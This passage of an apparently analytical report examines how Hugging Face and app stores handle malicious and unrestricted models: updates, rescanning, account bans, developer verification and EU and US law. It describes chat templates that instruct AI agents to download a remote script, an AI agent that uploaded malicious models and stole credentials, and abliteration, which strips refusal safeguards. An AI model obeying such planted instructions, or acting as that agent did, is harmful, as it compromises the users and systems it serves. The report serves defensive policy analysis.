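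### Following the latest version or fixing one

A malicious change does the most harm where users receive it automatically. Phones usually install app updates without asking, so someone who chose a harmless app in January could have a malicious version by March. The same system delivers fixes. After CamScanner's developers removed the advertising code that had carried the Necro malware, users could get a clean version through Google Play.

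Model users have no single update system. A program that requests a Hugging Face repository by name normally gets the latest version, so a server that reloads its model every night could pick up a malicious edit within a day. Someone who downloads a GGUF file by hand keeps that version until they replace it, which is why the malicious template never reached the earliest copies of the Mir2k models.

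A program can instead request one exact version, identified by its commit. Cornelißen recommends recording the commit and the file's hash, giving everyone on a team that same file, and checking each new version before adopting it. If anyone changes a single byte, the hash will no longer match. This protects well against malicious changes to a model that was originally harmless, and it takes very little effort.

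But a matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged, so the protection depends on the first check. A team that locked its version of a Mir2k model on 25 November would have avoided the malicious template but still had the hidden program. Anyone who stays on a locked version also misses the developer's later security fixes.

The hash also doesn't cover anything that other software downloads on a model's instructions. The timdedid templates contained instructions for AI agents to download a script from a website. Whoever controlled that site could change the script without altering the repository, so the hash would still match and a new scan of the model would detect no change. This is the closest equivalent on a hub to an app whose behaviour is controlled from the developer's server.

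Cautious users could also wait a week before adopting any new model or version. That would have been long enough to avoid the fake Qwen2 model and the active version of Mir2k. Waiting can work even if everyone does it, because researchers who scan the hub don't need a victim to alert them. A week's wait would have been less useful against the cryptocurrency campaign, which started in September and still had models online in late October.

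### Scanning again

A hub has reason to rescan a file when its owner changes it and when scanners improve. Hugging Face scans files at each commit, and in March 2025 its documentation also listed visits to a repository's page as a trigger. Scanning on visits would have kept results up to date for popular models whose owners had not edited them. If only commits trigger scans now, a malicious file could stay marked as clean long after scanners become able to detect it.

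Hugging Face may have improved on the old rule. In *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, Carreira and Quintero announced continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories. If this means that VirusTotal rechecks old files as antivirus companies add signatures, it should close much of the gap for known malware. It would help less against malicious templates, which may contain no malware.

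Rescanning alone would not stop an attacker who keeps uploading new models, although a hub could spare the computing time to rescan everything periodically. On 24 November 2026, the attacker in the case JFrog investigated uploaded a fake Llama model, and five hours later uploaded another under a new name. ThreatRoundup reports that Hugging Face showed no warning for the second model, although it disabled both that day.

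Comparing a new version with the old one could reveal more than scanning the new version alone. Apple already uses AI to flag suspicious changes in app updates. A similar system on Hugging Face could have flagged an account only days old that replaced its templates twice in one day. Honest developers edit templates too, so flagging template changes alone would cause many false alarms, but very few of their files would also have an 11 MB Windows program at the end.

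### Reaching people who already have the file

When a hub removes a model, copies remain on users' computers. Android partly addresses this problem with Play Protect, which can warn users about an app already on their phone. Hugging Face can put a warning on a repository's page, but people who already have the model may never revisit the page. Anyone can download a public model without an account, so the company often can't tell whom to contact.

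Even when a warning reaches users, they may not act on it. Android does not let ordinary security apps delete other apps, so NortonLifeLock could only alert its customers and ask them to remove the harmful ones. Shen and colleagues give two figures for how long these apps stayed on phones on average, 20 days and 24 days. A few users who ignored the alerts for months raised both averages. The most common family of harmful apps in the study lasted just under five days on average, and 79% of affected devices were rid of it sooner than that.

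Users removed malware fastest when the harm was obvious. They took about four hours on average to remove one family that locks the screen, and about half an hour to remove another that shows fake FBI warnings. Someone using an AI model that secretly copies passwords would not see the harm, so they would have no such reason to remove it quickly.

It would be more reliable for the programs that load models to check each file's hash against a shared list of hashes of malicious files. This would work even if the user had renamed the file, and companies could search their servers and internal collections in the same way. The list would need an entry for every malicious version of a file, because any change to a file produces a new hash. A GGUF file includes its chat template, so the two Mir2k models would have needed six entries, two for the originals and four for the edited versions.

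Taking an attacker's server offline can sometimes protect people without contacting them, because remaining copies of the malicious model then have nothing to connect to. Ali and Case reported the fake Qwen2 model to Amazon, whose cloud service hosted the attacker's server, and Amazon took action against it. The Mir2k program would be harder to cut off because it contacted its operator through Tor, a network that hides where a server is.

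People who have already run a malicious model need more than an instruction to delete it. In the cryptocurrency campaign, removing the mining program did not guarantee that the attacker had lost access, so Antipov advises owners to check the whole system and replace any passwords or keys accessible from it. Old copies can also come back. Shen and colleagues found that Samsung's phone-transfer tool had carried about 14,000 harmful files to 35,500 new phones, where they stayed for an average of 93 days. A company that restores an old collection of models from a backup could bring back malicious ones in the same way.

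### Copies on other hubs

Removal from one site also leaves copies on other sites available. Cornelißen found that the timdedid copy left on Ollama had the same hash as the malicious file from Hugging Face, so Ollama could have found it automatically if the two services had shared a list of malicious files' hashes. In the cryptocurrency campaign, Hugging Face and ModelScope both removed the attacker's accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Later, when Hugging Face blocked the most popular model, a copy under another account remained available.

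Harmful apps also move between markets. Shen and colleagues counted 3,553 that appeared in one market after their last sighting in another, although the paper later gives the number as 3,533. One app was seen first in the phone maker Oppo's market, on three devices, then in Vivo's, on two, and finally on Google Play, where it reached 215 devices in the sample. With so few sightings in the first two markets, an app that was available in all three throughout could look as if it had moved, so the true number of moves may be lower.

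The table compares how long these apps lasted in their new market with the average for all harmful apps there.

| Market | All harmful apps (days) | Apps that came from another market (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 77.6 | 57.9 |
| Bazaar | 65.8 | 63.8 |
| Samsung | 52.6 | 23.7 |
| Huawei | 30.0 | 63.5 |
| Xiaomi | 29.9 | 10.4 |
| Oppo | 28.3 | 10.3 |

In five of the six markets, harmful apps that came from another market disappeared sooner than average. Shen and colleagues think this is partly because detection in the first market had already produced signatures that the next one could use, and they recommend that markets cooperate on removals. In the sixth market, Huawei's, apps that came from another market lasted about twice as long as its other harmful apps, so the existence of a signature did not ensure quick removal.

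## Who answers for an upload and which rules the host enforces

Removing a malicious file does little good if the person who uploaded it can upload another. Stores therefore also check developers' identities and close the accounts of those who break the rules. A ban can stop an attacker's next app even if no scanner would have recognised it, but only if the attacker can't easily open a new account.

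### Account bans

Apple terminated 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, about 0.3% of its 60.6 million registered developers. It cited export controls for 333 of the terminations and fraud for the others. Developers filed 10,127 appeals against terminations, and Apple restored 499 accounts.

Apple may restore so few accounts because it seldom bans honest developers, or because it seldom admits a mistake. The low number of appeals, about one for every 19 terminations, gives some support to the first explanation. Someone who had lost a real business would have good reason to appeal, while a fraudster would be more likely to open another account. But Apple counts accounts, not people, so the total could represent 150,000 fraudsters or 2,000 with nearly a hundred accounts each.

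Google banned 333,000 accounts in 2023, 158,000 in 2024 and just over 80,000 in 2025. Bans fell by 76% over those two years, while the number of apps Google blocked fell by only 23%. Google blocked about seven apps per banned account in 2023 and about 22 in 2025. It says developer verification and other measures have made it harder for bad actors to get in. The figures fit that explanation, since people who can't easily open new accounts would have to submit more apps from each one. But the figures would also fit if Google had become slower to ban people. Many blocked apps also probably come from developers who broke a rule by accident and kept their accounts.

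Banning accounts is most useful when attackers reuse them. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* covers research by Acronis, a security company, on ClawHub, a site that distributes add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. Acronis found 575 malicious add-ons from only 13 developer accounts, an average of 44 each, so tracing one add-on to its account would probably have revealed dozens more. If ClawHub routinely traced add-ons this way, attackers would presumably spread their uploads over more accounts, to an extent that would depend on how difficult or expensive it is to open new ones.

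### Verification outside the official store

A developer whom Google bans from its store can still offer the same app on a web page. In August 2025 Google announced a plan to close this gap. Certified Android phones, those that come with Google's own apps, would install an app only if a verified developer had registered it. Developers would give Google their legal name and contact details, in some cases with an official identity document, and register each app's name and the key they use to sign it. Google scheduled the requirement to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and to reach other countries from 2027.

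Google also created an account type that lets students and hobbyists skip the full check if they distribute their apps to only a limited number of devices. This seems a sensible compromise, because most malware must reach many victims to be worth the effort.

Open-source developers objected. F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, warned in September 2025 that the plan would end the project in its current form. F-Droid builds many of its apps from public source code and signs them itself. It can't make volunteers register with Google, and if it registered their apps in its own name, it would take over the exclusive right to distribute them. Other critics objected to handing identity documents to a company whose store they had chosen to avoid. Some developers, such as those who write tools for dissidents, also have good reasons to stay anonymous.

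Google responded in November 2025 by promising a separate procedure that would let experienced users install unverified apps after several warnings. That answers part of F-Droid's complaint, but criminals could talk victims through the procedure over the phone. Google said it would design the procedure to resist such pressure.

The worry about central control has some basis. In 2025, Apple removed 2,045 apps from national versions of its store at governments' demand, 1,213 of them in Russia. If Google can block an unregistered app wherever it comes from, governments will have a reason to make similar demands about apps outside Google's store, and to ask who wrote them.

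### What Hugging Face knows about its uploaders

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) require much less. To open an account, a user must give an email address, a username and a full name. The user must be at least 13 and the information must be accurate, but the section on accounts doesn't describe any check of either.

Under Hugging Face's terms, uploaders accept sole responsibility for what they post and agree to cover the company's costs if it leads to a legal claim. Hugging Face can remove content or close an account at any time, with or without a reason. People who download a model do so at their own risk, and for a free service Hugging Face limits its liability to $50, except in cases such as fraud or gross negligence. A victim would therefore have to pursue the uploader, which has little chance of success if the account uses a false name.

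Two attacks in autumn 2026 show how far an identity check might have helped. In the one that JFrog investigated, an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, published a second malicious model under a new username within hours of the first. According to ThreatRoundup, both usernames belonged to the same account, whose internal ID number had not changed, so Hugging Face could connect them without identity documents. Between the two models, the account had also uploaded nine malformed repositories to probe how software loads a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A limit on what an account can publish on its first day would have obstructed this attack, with little inconvenience to most honest newcomers.

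The attacker also depended on the account to receive stolen passwords and keys, so when Hugging Face disabled the account's repositories, the attacker could no longer collect the stolen data.

Finding the person responsible is harder. During its test, the agent leaked its OpenAI key, a database password and its task list, far more than Hugging Face asks for at sign-up. JFrog still couldn't identify whoever was directing it, partly because the agent reached GPT-5.4 through a reseller.

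Pluto Security's case of fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency is better evidence for identity checks, because the attacker came back after a ban. Antipov reports that the campaign used seven accounts and targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics chips. The malicious code disguised its miner as a Linux system process and deleted any rival miners it found. Later the attacker added a script that could break out of a container, which isolates software on a server.

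Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. That is about $700 for each of the seven accounts, so the campaign would have lost money if every account had required a false identity costing more. However, one repository had nearly nine-tenths of the downloads, so the attacker might have earned most of the money from a single account. Verification would also do less to deter someone stealing company passwords, which can be worth far more than $5,000.

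Attackers can also use easily created accounts to make a repository look popular. Claw Times reports that 667 accounts had liked the fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer investigated, and that most of them appeared to be automatically generated. Its 244,000 downloads may have been inflated too. Users often treat likes and downloads as a sign that other people have tried a model safely, so a hub could protect them by counting only likes from established accounts.

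None of this helps when a genuine developer uploads something harmful without knowing it, as CamScanner's developers did, or when an attacker takes over a trusted account. Verifying everyone who shares a model would also be a heavy burden. A hub could instead require verification only for repositories that include program code or pickle files. Both of the autumn attackers would then have had to identify themselves, but people could still publish weights anonymously in safetensors.

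### Models that can harm other people

The harms discussed so far fall on the person who downloads the model. Hubs also host models that do what their users want but can harm other people. These models contain no malware for a scanner to detect, so the host has to decide what it is willing to distribute.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the hub had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". All three terms mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. Abliteration relies on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery determines whether it refuses a request. Without that part, the model becomes much more willing to comply.

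The 6,500 models were about 0.2% of those on the hub. The count relies on tags that uploaders choose, so it misses any altered model without one. It also includes models too weak to help with anything dangerous. The more capable ones are a greater concern. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request.

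Hugging Face's content policy seems to cover some of these models. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. The ban applies much more clearly to a model whose uploader advertises it for cyberattacks than to one that answers every question, which isn't necessarily designed for any of this.

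Hugging Face has not applied the rule consistently, even in clear cases. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader's other unrestricted models stayed online, including another GLM-5.3 that, according to the uploader, refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader's GLM-5.3 also stayed online, although its page described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that it produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and not the others.

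According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. The available reasons are an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or "other", with no separate category for malware. A public report can warn other visitors, but it also alerts an attacker and may put off people who don't want to accuse someone openly.

Hosts have a longer record of enforcing rules on sexual deepfakes. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent central to its rules, including consent to how people's identities are represented. Yet in 2025 404 Media found more than 5,000 image models on the hub that were designed to recreate the likeness of real people. Civitai, another model-sharing site, had banned the models under pressure from payment processors, and its users then copied them to Hugging Face. As with malicious apps, material banned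 by one host moved to another with looser enforcement.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed only some of the models that the publication sent it. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many similar tools still on the site. Most of the uploaders identified earlier also seemed to have kept their accounts, although Hugging Face had deleted some or all of their content. Uploaders who risk losing only their files have little reason to stop. Deepfake models like these should also be easier to police than unrestricted language models, because many are made to imitate a particular person.

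### The case for hosting unrestricted models

Makers of unrestricted models argue that removing safeguards doesn't make a model malicious. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the abliteration tool Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine". He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that such models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but he thinks distributing them freely creates obvious risks.

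Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had this problem itself when it investigated a break-in on its systems in July. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its attempts to analyse the malware. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. This is a strong argument for letting defenders run capable models themselves, but a weaker one for abliteration, because Axios describes GLM-5.2 as newly released and doesn't mention anyone removing its safeguards.

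Another argument against a ban is that it would achieve little, because anyone with the right tool can remove the safeguards from an ordinary open-weight model. Woodward replies that a determined criminal doing this alone is different from a popular site offering the result to everyone. That seems right for unskilled attackers, who gain the most from a finished download, but a ban would only slightly inconvenience skilled ones.

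Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, since nobody can take a model back after its release. Stokel-Walker reports that Arditi felt "a bit torn" and wants researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly all their restrictions.

GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, allows software that can serve both attack and defence, and assumes good intentions. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict access to a specific item to disrupt an attack in progress. Read literally, Hugging Face's ban on content that attempts to generate malicious code is stricter. It has no exception for research and would cover much of what security teams use. If a host can't apply a rule as written, it has to decide case by case, and uploaders can't predict the outcome.

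Unrestricted models can also endanger the people who download them. All five malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 were supposedly "uncensored", according to ThreatRoundup. Attackers may have chosen the label because it attracts people who are used to ignoring warnings, or because such models are popular.

### What EU and US law requires

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general law that makes a host inspect every upload for malware. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for a user's illegal content as long as the host doesn't know about it and acts quickly once it does. It also rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store. Hugging Face could therefore stop scanning models without violating the Act, though it might learn of malicious ones only from other people's reports.

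The act does require a host to provide an electronic way to report illegal content and to give the uploader reasons if it removes something. Unless they are small companies, platforms that publish users' content must also handle complaints and suspend people who frequently post obviously illegal content. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face's users can take a moderation dispute to a certified outside body, which the act also requires.

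An app store, like any platform where consumers can make contracts with traders, must also collect each trader's name, address, contact and payment details and proof of identity, and make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable. This duty probably doesn't cover volunteers who give away models. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks they create and pay for independent audits. The European Commission has put the App Store and Google Play in this group. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, according to Huang, but the EU threshold can also count people who visit without an account.

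Two newer EU laws put most of their duties on whoever makes the product. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, with some exemptions for open-source releases. A host does not become a provider just by storing someone else's model. Under the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December 2027, hosting software in an open repository does not in itself count as supplying it to the market.

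In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects a host that removes objectionable material in good faith. It doesn't block federal criminal charges or copyright claims. Congress passed it in 1996 with websites and forums in mind, so it is less certain how far it covers damage done by a model file. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against a host that makes deceptive claims about its own service, including false promises about security.

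Congress has sometimes given hosts narrower duties. A 2024 law banned app stores from distributing apps controlled by certain foreign adversaries, and Apple removed 39 apps by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, from its US store. Apple restored them in February 2025 after an executive order. A store can easily follow such a law because it knows which apps to remove. A duty to find unknown malware would be much harder to define, let alone meet.

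The Take It Down Act also covers only images, not the models that make them. Since May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. If the law applies to a hub, a woman who found a deepfake model of herself there could have the sample pictures removed while the model stayed available.

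Hugging Face's own policy goes further than either body of law in one clause, which requires users to take appropriate steps before uploading a model to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists the clause under a heading about Australian users, and it probably reflects Australia's online safety rules, which have a category for sites that distribute models. If so, a regulator can get a hub to change its terms, but a duty on uploaders has little effect unless the hub checks whether they have met it.

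### What Nvidia's purchase would change

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. These questions are not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit.

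Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips, and he lists safety among the things Nvidia's engineers could improve. Nvidia could more easily pay for a few dozen reviewers, who would cost almost nothing compared with the purchase price. As a richer owner, it would also have more to lose from lawsuits and regulators.

Nvidia has other incentives to keep the rules light. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) presents the purchase as part of Nvidia's effort to extend its dominance from chips to the software that developers use. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it gains when more of these models are in use, including unrestricted ones. A rule that slowed uploads or drove developers to another hub would work against these interests.

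Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. It would therefore set the rules for a hub where its own models compete with other companies', much as Apple does in the App Store. If Hugging Face then removed a competitor's model as unsafe, the competitor could reasonably ask whether Nvidia's models had passed the same checks. Published criteria and an outside appeal would make that question easier to answer. But Hugging Face's current policy also lets it act case by case against new machine-learning risks, and ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets out no criteria or process for this.
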